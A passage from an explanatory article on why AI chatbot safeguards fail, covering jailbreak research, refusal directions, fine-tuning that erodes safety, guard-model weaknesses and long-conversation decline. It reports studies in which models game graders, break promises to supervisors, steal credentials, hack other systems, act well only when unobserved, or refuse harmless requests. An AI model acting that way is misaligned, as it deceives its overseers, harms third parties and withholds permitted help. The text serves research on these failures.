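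Small changes to the starting point make a large difference. If C is (1, 1), x is −0.5 and the answer tips after one desirable output, but if C is (1, 0.25), x is +0.25 and the answer is undesirable immediately. When C is (1, 2), shortening D slightly to (0.8, −1) prevents the tip, because D's dot product with B falls to 0.8, which is less than B's dot product with itself.

Earlier parts of a conversation can therefore bring a tip forward or delay it. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) gives a version of the formula that adds up the influence of every item in the conversation. With the paper's example vectors, two neutral items lead to two desirable outputs before the tip. Adding two items that lean towards D reduces that to one, and adding two that lean the other way raises it to four.

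*Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Live Science's article on the version published in *Patterns* in October 2026, reports that the order of prompts can also change a chatbot's answers. The formula alone can't produce that effect, because a sum is the same in any order. Order would have to affect the answers through the model's earlier replies, or through features of real models that the formula leaves out.

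### Testing the formula

The formula can be derived by algebra alone for a single head with the simplest possible settings, but whether it describes a real model has to be tested. In their main test, Johnson and Huo used the formula to predict whether undesirable output would come immediately or after a delay. They asked seven models, with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, three loaded questions ("Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?"). Before each prediction, they let the model write one token and included it in C. The prediction was right in 19 of 21 cases.

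Johnson and Huo compare that result with a coin toss, which is too easy a standard because most of the cases tipped immediately. In the earlier version of the test, with six models, always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13 of 18 cases, and the formula was right in 16. Someone with a 72% chance of being right on each case would match or beat the formula about 9% of the time. Even that calculation favors the formula, because it treats the 18 cases as independent when they involve the same three questions and several closely related models. Huo and Johnson (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*.

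The prediction and the outcome also overlap, because Johnson and Huo based the prediction on the model's internal vectors and mainly used the same kind of vectors to decide when undesirable output had appeared. As a check, they classified the generated sentences by meaning for the six smaller models, and the two methods agreed in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its tokens with "The Earth is flat", so its vector is close to D. A warning system with this weakness could raise a false alarm when a chatbot corrects a user's mistake.

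The choice of phrases matters too, because B and D each come from only six. Johnson and Huo report that the averages were stable with larger sets. But when they resampled the six phrases to see how much the results varied, the margin of error included zero for many combinations of model and question, so even the direction of the prediction is uncertain in those cases.

The lengths of the vectors may also be a problem. B·D can exceed B·B only if D is longer than B, so if all vectors had the same length, an answer that began well would never tip. Johnson and Huo keep the vectors' original lengths and note that differences based on angle alone are typically 10 to 100 times smaller. The formula may therefore partly measure which set of phrases has the longer average vector, and that could depend on wording as well as meaning.

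They offer two further pieces of evidence that the mechanism also operates in more realistic models. In one, they followed x through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B, the largest of the seven. It was slightly negative in the early layers, which would have favoured the desirable answer, and then grew towards the undesirable one, reaching as much as 405 times its early size. For a control question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. This is probably their most interesting result, because it suggests that the competition between the two answers arises in the layers rather than in the input, but it comes from only four questions and a single model.

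The other evidence comes from 50 versions of a network, each with different random starting values. All 50 tipped within 12 steps, and 40 tipped at step five, one step later than the simple formula predicts. But each network was a single untrained transformer layer working on the same toy vectors, with the simplest possible attention settings plus a little noise. The experiment shows that the effect persists despite small disturbances and a few standard components, but it cannot show what happens in a trained model, whose settings are very different.

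GPT-2, a real trained model, tips without ever having had safety training. It also tips when the software always picks the most likely token, so sampling randomness is not a necessary cause. Johnson and Huo point out that commercial chatbots with safety training also shift to undesirable output, and conclude that safety training reshapes the mechanism without removing it. But two systems can show the same symptom for different reasons. A model that nobody has taught to prefer one answer over another has no guardrail that could fail, so when it writes that the Earth is flat, it is making a factual error.

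None of the seven models had safety training, and the newest dates from 2023. Johnson and Huo have only indirect evidence about current chatbots, because outsiders cannot see the internal vectors. They note that several patterns in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's ChatGPT study fit the formula, such as harm rates that differ by topic and rise as a conversation goes on, but many other theories would also predict that some topics are riskier than others. They also calculated x for eight prompts from that study, and the sign was as predicted every time, but they used Pythia-12B, not ChatGPT. Their separate comparison with logs of real conversations did not use the vectors.

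No one seems to have independently tested the tipping formula itself so far. Huo and Johnson cite outside physics research that examines a related claim. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) checked whether the same kind of dot-product calculation, applied to individual heads in GPT-2, could predict the model's preference between a right and a wrong answer. They used 20 factual prompts, such as one about the capital of Germany. Of the model's 144 heads, the best predictor had a correlation of about −0.70 with the final output. The minus sign means it tended to push against the model's choice.

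Picking the best of 144 heads on only 20 prompts is risky. If the heads were independent and none were related to the output, the best would still look this good roughly one time in ten. Bhattacharjee and Lee then disabled that head on one prompt, and the gap between the right and wrong answers barely moved, from −0.85 to −0.88. Disabling a control head, which had predicted little, moved it to −1.72. They conclude that many heads contribute and that their roles vary with context. That conclusion is reasonable given the data, but it counts against using one effective head to represent the whole model.

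Johnson and Huo have become more careful about how much they claim a single attention head explains. In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), they expected large models to be only "very crudely similar" to a single head. In July 2026, Huo and Johnson wrote of the single-head picture's "massive over-simplifications" and derived a more general condition for tipping that applies to any number of layers. The original formula is a special case with one layer and without the shortcut that carries each layer's input forward. Extra layers preserve more of the prompt's influence, which delays the tip. They say their theory does not cover every kind of failure.

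Even if the formula is right, failure is not inevitable. Johnson and Huo accept that training could in principle separate B and D so far that desirable output becomes permanently stable (an infinite n*), but they worry that a new topic or a hostile prompt could bring the dangerous conditions back. That is plausible, but it would mean that failure also depends on how thoroughly training has covered the topics people ask about, not on the architecture alone. A guard model that reads the finished reply could also catch a tip into undesirable output before the user sees it. The formula is exact for a toy model, but so far it has been only weakly tested on small real ones.

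### What the mathematical proofs rule out

Wolf, Wies, Avnery and colleagues (2023) tried to settle the question by proof in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a model might write a score for some behaviour, from −1 (worst) to +1. They then study the average score after a given prompt.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one better behaved. The bad source has a weight α, which can be tiny but not zero. The proof also assumes that the bad source's text stays distinguishable from the other's by at least β per sentence on average. Under these assumptions, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source. The length of that prompt grows with log(1/α) and with 1/β.

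The reasoning is a form of Bayesian updating. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the bad source counts as evidence that the bad source is the one writing, and the model continues accordingly. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad source are roughly

α/(1−α) × exp(βn)

If α is one in a million and β is 0.5, both invented values, the two sources become equally likely after about 28 sentences. Further training that cut α to one in a trillion would make the behaviour a million times rarer, but would only double the prompt needed to bring it out, to about 56 sentences, because each sentence multiplies the odds. Wolf and colleagues also show that a well-chosen instruction at the start, much like a system prompt, forces an attacker to write a longer prompt but does not make the attack impossible.

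In a real chatbot, a weight above zero is plausible, since the rule that turns scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The assumption about β is more doubtful. It requires bad text to keep working as evidence throughout the prompt, but training might teach a model not to join in after a long run of abusive text. The theorem also does not cover guardrails outside the model. A deployer can limit the length of a conversation, filter it, or suspend the account long before the odds shift.

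Filters also have limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any filter could block every output with a forbidden meaning, starting with outputs that are computer programs. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do. Since some harmful outputs are programs, no filter can classify every output correctly.

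Another of their arguments is that if a model is capable enough to write its answer in a code that only the user can reverse, any innocent-looking string might stand for something forbidden. A filter that sees only the output would then have to block everything or let some harmful content through. They also point out that a user can ask for forbidden content in pieces that are each allowed, as may have happened in GAO's covert test.

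These results assume that a filter must be right every time. Rice's theorem covers all possible programs, however long they are or run, while a chatbot writes short programs that a filter can often judge well enough. A filter can also read the user's request along with the reply, and it can refuse anything it cannot interpret, though it will then wrongly refuse more often. The argument about pieces is harder to rebut, because it needs no advanced mathematics and describes something ordinary users can do. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the matter as a security problem and control who can get what, instead of relying on a filter to judge meaning perfectly.

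Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion from cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computing that more machines cannot speed up. A powerful model with enough time can open the message and respond to it, but a faster filter with less computing power cannot.

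Using such puzzles, they prove that for some models there are harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. They prove a similar result for output filters. Both results rely on cryptographic security assumptions, as does most modern cryptography. They infer that external filters without access to a model's internal workings cannot guarantee safety, so the model itself needs good judgment.

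The proof's central assumption fits current practice quite well, because companies usually choose guard models that are much smaller and cheaper than the model they protect. Other parts of the proof are further from everyday use. It shows that vulnerable models exist, but not that every commercial chatbot is vulnerable. The main model would have to carry out a long and exact calculation, then act on the result without its own safety training preventing it. Models that can run code are more likely to manage the calculation than models that only write text. A company could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, or let it read the model's reasoning, where the hidden message might be readable. Both remedies cost money, and the second requires looking inside the system, as Ball and colleagues recommend.

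None of these proofs relies on attention or any other feature of the transformer. They apply to any system that can produce harmful text and follow complicated instructions, so replacing the transformer would not avoid the limits they establish. The proofs also don't show how often guardrails fail in practice, or explain why failure rates differ so widely between chatbots subject to the same theoretical limits.

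## What does safety training leave uncovered?

Companies train their chatbots differently, which might explain why some fail much more often than others. The impossibility proofs cannot explain this variation.

A model learns potentially harmful knowledge from the large and varied text it is first trained on. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The examples used to teach refusal cover a much narrower range than the original text. They make the model likely to refuse requests that resemble them, but the harmful knowledge remains in the model. If the developer tests the model on similar requests, it will refuse almost all of them, and the test will show little about how it responds to other kinds.

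### Two causes proposed in 2023

Much later work starts from an explanation by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Objectives compete because training pushes a model towards several goals at once. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, training roughly maximised

score for preferred answers − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

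where β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term can reward both helpful answers and proper refusals. The other two hold the model close to what it learned before safety training, when it had no particular habit of refusing. A jailbreak can exploit this by wording a request so that a refusal would conflict with the model's other training.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, could not understand harmful requests written in a certain encoding. The more capable GPT-4 could understand them, and it answered about a third in one version of the test. GPT-4's safety training had probably never covered such text. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, because each new ability gives safety training more to cover.

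They tested 30 jailbreak methods, most of them based on these two ideas, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The 32 harmful requests came from the companies' own safety testing. When the requests were asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude none. For every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model. On another 317 requests, which both models refused when asked plainly, the three best methods together got answers to 96% from GPT-4 and 99% from Claude.

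The two ideas are clearly good at predicting which attacks will work. Their predictive success is weaker evidence that they are the real causes, because outsiders could not see the training data, and Wei and colleagues describe their own confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for such failures insufficiently understood and treated the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

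Mismatched generalisation has since gained some support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the theory that combining attack techniques, each of which a model could resist alone, would produce a prompt outside what safety training had covered. It reports that the results support this. The higher failure rates that Bengio and colleagues reviewed for languages scarce in training data fit the same pattern.

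The bigger change since 2023 is that researchers have studied the internal workings of open models, which anyone can inspect. They found that refusal can be fragile even for requests that safety training covered.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

The chance of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

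Safety training can make harmful responses very rare just by making the model less likely to begin one, even if it remains likely to continue one that has begun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model produces a harmful opening 0.1% of the time and continues harmfully after 60% of those openings. It then fails on only 0.06% of attempts and looks very safe. But if anything gets it past the opening, it fails 60% of the time.

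*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models mainly on a set of 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with safety training, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Google's Gemma opened its replies just as repetitively.

They then tested versions of the two models without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% (Llama-2) and 85% (Gemma) of the requests. When the researchers began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2% and 1%. The models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching them how to begin one.

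To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the models with and without safety training, token by token, along harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i in the model with safety training and q_i its probability in the model without. D is zero when the two models agree completely. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Consistent with that, when the researchers started Llama-2-7B-Chat five tokens into a harmful answer, it carried on harmfully 42% of the time, and after 40 tokens, 57%.

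The likely reason is that training rarely reaches the later tokens. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise. This also helps explain why a model that usually refuses sometimes gives a harmful answer under random sampling, since one unlikely token at the start can be enough to avoid the refusal.

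The form of the answer may matter for the same reason. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports weaker refusals in two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, when the models have to answer with a letter. A reply that must begin with a letter such as A or B cannot begin the way a refusal usually does.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further to recover from harmful openings, using 256 examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Afterward, the model carried on from a five-token harmful opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42%, and from a 40-token opening 4.5% of the time. The training also helped against attacks that its examples did not directly imitate. Harmful answers fell from 55% to 11% in a test that varied the sampling settings. The success rate of an automated search for jailbreaks fell from 37% to 18%. The model became slightly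 less useful, with its answers beating those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

Another repair is to train the model in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did this with three models and measured how strongly it suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. Shallow refusal therefore seems to be a fault of particular training methods, and developers can reduce it a good deal without changing the architecture.

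### A direction for refusing

Another sign of fragility is how little of a model's internal activity refusal seems to depend on. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors inside each model for each group and took the difference:

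r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

This gives a direction in the model's internal space. The researchers computed it at many points in each model and kept the version that affected refusal most while changing little else.

The researchers removed that direction by subtracting from every vector the part that points along it. If the direction were the second entry in a list of two numbers, (3, 2) would become (3, 0). Without the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma replied that such information could be dangerous.

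On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B originally answered none. Without the direction, it answered 22.6% with its usual safety-minded system prompt and 79.9% with no system prompt. In this model, the system prompt evidently made up for much of the missing refusal. It made little difference to Qwen 7B, which answered 79.2% with a system prompt and 74.8% without. The results mean that safety training had left the models' harmful abilities intact and added a fairly simple mechanism for refusing. Only someone who has a copy of the model can remove the direction, so a ChatGPT user could not do it.

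Later work complicates the idea that a single switch controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear or impossible requests. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

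The same review reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions in a model's activations for recognising harm and for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the internal sign of harm in place. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a similar sign persisted well into harmful answers. It became clearer as the answer went on, provided the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and measured the sign at that point.

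In at least some cases, a model detects the harm in an unfamiliar request but still does not refuse it. This somewhat changes the 2023 explanation, mismatched generalisation, which suggests that the model answers such requests because its safety training has not taught it to detect the harm in them. The change is fairly good news for developers, because they can try to read the internal sign of harm directly and block the answer, even if the model does not stop by itself.

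### Losing safety through harmless fine-tuning

The telephone company might want its support assistant to sound more like its staff. It could take a model that already has safety training and train it further on a few thousand old support conversations. This further training, called fine-tuning, can make the model less safe even if nothing in the conversations is harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second collection, Dolly, also raised the share for both models. Harmful training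 data did far more damage, with ten examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Mixing refusals into the new training data helped only partly. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still well above the original 5.5%.

Refusal may be shallow, meaning that it depends mostly on the first few tokens of a model's reply. This would explain why further training can easily remove it. In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmful examples and found that the first few tokens of its replies changed the most. Six small updates raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

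They tested this with a fine-tuning method that strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens and only weakly restricted changes to later ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless chat summaries raised Llama-2's failure rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the new method raised it only to 3.2% and produced summaries that were almost as good. After training on harmful examples, the failure rate was 4.6% with the new method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could build in a restriction like this, but it could not impose one on people who download an open model.

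Some models are more vulnerable than others. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same summaries, Gemma's failure rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. A deployer therefore has to test the new version to find out whether fine-tuning has weakened its safety.

### Learning what the grader rewards

The failures described so far come from safety training that is too narrow or too easily undone. Reinforcement learning can also teach bad behaviour directly. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check. For programming tasks, it is often a set of tests that the code must pass.

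A grader never captures exactly what the developer wants. If a model can pass the tests by altering the test file, training rewards that as much as actually solving the problem. Developers call this reward hacking. People can reward the wrong thing too, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

A model might go further and learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. This strategy, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect with ordinary tests. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model will be honest, just like a model that follows its developer's intentions. The two models behave differently only when what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants.

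Researchers at OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research created that situation artificially in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what leadership wants, never how an AI system behaves, so the models had no described AI behavior to imitate.

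Researchers tested two copies of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke promise, grader wants task finished | Broke promise, grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
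| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two early in training and by nearly 70 late in training. The late copy's 87% rate was about the same before it had read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But it became honest when documents taught it that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership did not.

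A result from one task could be a fluke, so Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks and four copies saved during training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear in some sets of tasks and doubtful in others. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties instead, the results changed much less during training.

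The same test also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in that one run of o3. It is weaker evidence about the chatbots people use, which do have safety training. The tasks were also short, and training on invented documents may have unintended effects on a model. But safety training often relies on graders too. If a model has learned to do whatever scores well, more safety training might only teach it to recognize when a grader is likely to be checking.

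A 2024 study that Anthropic describes looked at how gaming a task could, in principle, develop into worse behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then did worse things that the training was not meant to teach. In simulations, it stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It also gave advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. A copy saved before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

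The model still appeared well behaved in tests where there was no obvious grader or nothing to gain by misbehaving. The experiment shows that a developer could accidentally cause serious misbehaviour by choosing tasks carelessly, and that many of the usual tests would miss it. It does not show how Anthropic's released models behave, because Anthropic deliberately left in faults that it normally tries to remove.

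One remedy is to remove every opportunity to cheat, but Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Another is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, so that it does not learn to break rules in general. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to teach the same message through about 56,000 invented documents, then trained models on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Apparently, a model can learn a statement about cheating without that statement determining what it learns when it is rewarded for cheating.

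### Guard models and unfamiliar prompts

A separate guard model might catch what the main model's safety training misses, but guard models also learn from examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. The most accurate guard model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones.

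Those figures are not quite comparable. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which most guard models correctly let through, while only ten of the new prompts were harmless. A guard model that approved everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it was no worse at detecting harm. Young's other results allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught. The table gives ranges because it is not known how each model handled the ten harmless new prompts.

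| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best models got much worse. LlamaGuard-3-8B did not, despite an apparent gap of 26 points, because it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets.

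Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that this is unproven. The new prompts, which Young designed to probe for weaknesses, may simply be harder. Either way, a deployer who chose a guard model by its score on public prompts could be badly misled.

In 11 to 14% of their responses, two of the ten guard models answered the prompt instead of judging it, and some of those answers were harmful. According to Young, developers had built these guard models from general chat models, and some prompts made them respond as chat models again. If so, they had the same weakness as the models they were supposed to protect, in that safety training had not removed their earlier abilities.

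### How much does training explain?

Models with similar architectures fail at very different rates, which is the best argument that training is the main cause of guardrail failures. In the McGill audit, Gemini's app failed in 67% of runs and Claude Haiku in 2%. In 2023, one role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained to refuse harmful role play.

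Comparisons between companies are hard to interpret because companies keep the details of their architectures secret and their products may have different filters. Experiments that change only the training are more convincing. The two copies of o3, taken from different stages of training, responded very differently to the grader's wishes. Training Llama-2 on 256 examples, mixed with ordinary ones, cut the rate at which it continued harmful openings from 42% to 2.8% without changing its architecture.

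No training has yet brought the failure rate to zero. Even the repaired Llama-2 sometimes continued a harmful answer. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but it answered each of the 32 requests under at least one other attack. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it had probably learned to avoid the format more than the harm. A model that refuses all 330 requests in a test could still fail on almost 1% of similar ones, according to the rule of thumb for samples without failures.

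Comparing transformers with one another also cannot reveal a weakness that they all share. If every road in a country is icy, the differences between drivers' accident rates will come mostly from how they drive, even though the ice contributes to nearly every crash. Similarly, training could account for most of the difference between a 67% failure rate and a 2% one, while something common to all the models keeps the failure rate from reaching zero. That common factor might be the single stream of tokens, the limits that Wolf and colleagues proved, or just that nobody has yet trained a model on enough kinds of harmful request.

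## What changes when a chatbot is put into a product?

A model's failure rate may change when a company puts it into a product, even though its architecture and training stay the same. Most safety tests send a model one short message and score the reply. In a product, the same message may come after hours of conversation, with documents the software has looked up, or through a voice app. The model may also be a compressed copy of the one the developer tested.

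### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about ChatGPT users in acute distress, OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not include failure rates in the statement.

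In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured a decline of this kind in three open models. One copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, either getting specialised medical advice or getting information about building weapons, and another copy answered. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 4, a guard model, classified as safe.

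| Model | Goal | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell steeply during the conversation, whereas the simple formula for repeated attempts assumes that every reply has the same chance of failing. A persistent user therefore gets more tries and a higher chance of success on later ones. After 30 to 40 messages, Llama Guard rated about half or more of the user's messages as safe while the share of safe replies kept falling, so replies can get worse even when the user's messages do not. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier requests and concessions make further concessions more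 likely because they remain in the text the model reads. They also warn that a mild-looking message can still pursue a harmful goal. The study used only two goals and one automated judge, so the exact rates may not apply to other conversations.

Chatbot replies can also get worse over a long conversation without becoming more harmful. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), researchers had a model play children talking to chatbots. The quality of the replies often fell over the conversation, mainly because of more generic refusals and less emotional support rather than a general increase in harmful content.

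### What OpenAI changed

A week after its August 2025 statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

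*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. Suppose a user talks on Monday about wanting to hurt a relative, then opens a new chat on Wednesday and asks when that relative's street is quietest. Without a note from Monday, the question looks harmless. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

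OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's training and policies so that it makes better use of context, and reported these gains in safe responses:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate cannot be the 95% reported earlier, because a 50% improvement would take it above 100%. The May tests must therefore have been harder, and OpenAI describes them as challenging cases.

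The summaries seem to do ordinary users little harm. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT refuse a harmless request days later, and the user would have no obvious way to tell why.

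### Is it the length or the content?

A company could cap or restart conversations if length itself weakens guardrails, but it would do better to monitor the content if the cause is what people and chatbots have already written.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the best-known collection of real conversations that went badly. The collection comes from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A Gemini model labelled every message using 28 codes for behaviours such as a user expressing delusional beliefs or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. On a sample of 560 judgements, the Gemini model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

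Moore and colleagues checked the most serious user messages by hand. After 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. They did worse after 82 messages about violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 17% of cases and encouraging the user in a third, although the figure for encouragement also appears as 17% in one passage of the paper.

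Johnson and Huo, the physicists behind the tipping formula, used the collection to test whether earlier content or length better predicts an undesirable reply. They analysed 207,443 chatbot messages with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It expresses each effect as an odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied when a factor increases by one step. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% chance to about 34%, or a 1% chance to about 4.5%.

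| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| User's previous message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Johnson and Huo conclude that content causes the damage, as their theory predicts, and that the result rules out explanations based on length alone. The data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it.

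One problem is that the same codes supplied both the predictors and the outcome. The Gemini model also saw the three preceding messages whenever it labelled a new one. If an alarming message made Gemini more likely to label the next reply as undesirable, the regression would find a link even where the chatbot had behaved well. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression tests whether undesirable content carries forward, not whether their formula describes what happens inside the model.

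Controlling for earlier content can also hide an effect of conversation length. Suppose long conversations are dangerous because they give harmful content time to build up. A regression that controls for that content will show little effect of length, even though ending the conversation early would have prevented the harm. An odds ratio near 1 for length is therefore compatible with OpenAI's experience of weaker safeguards in long conversations.

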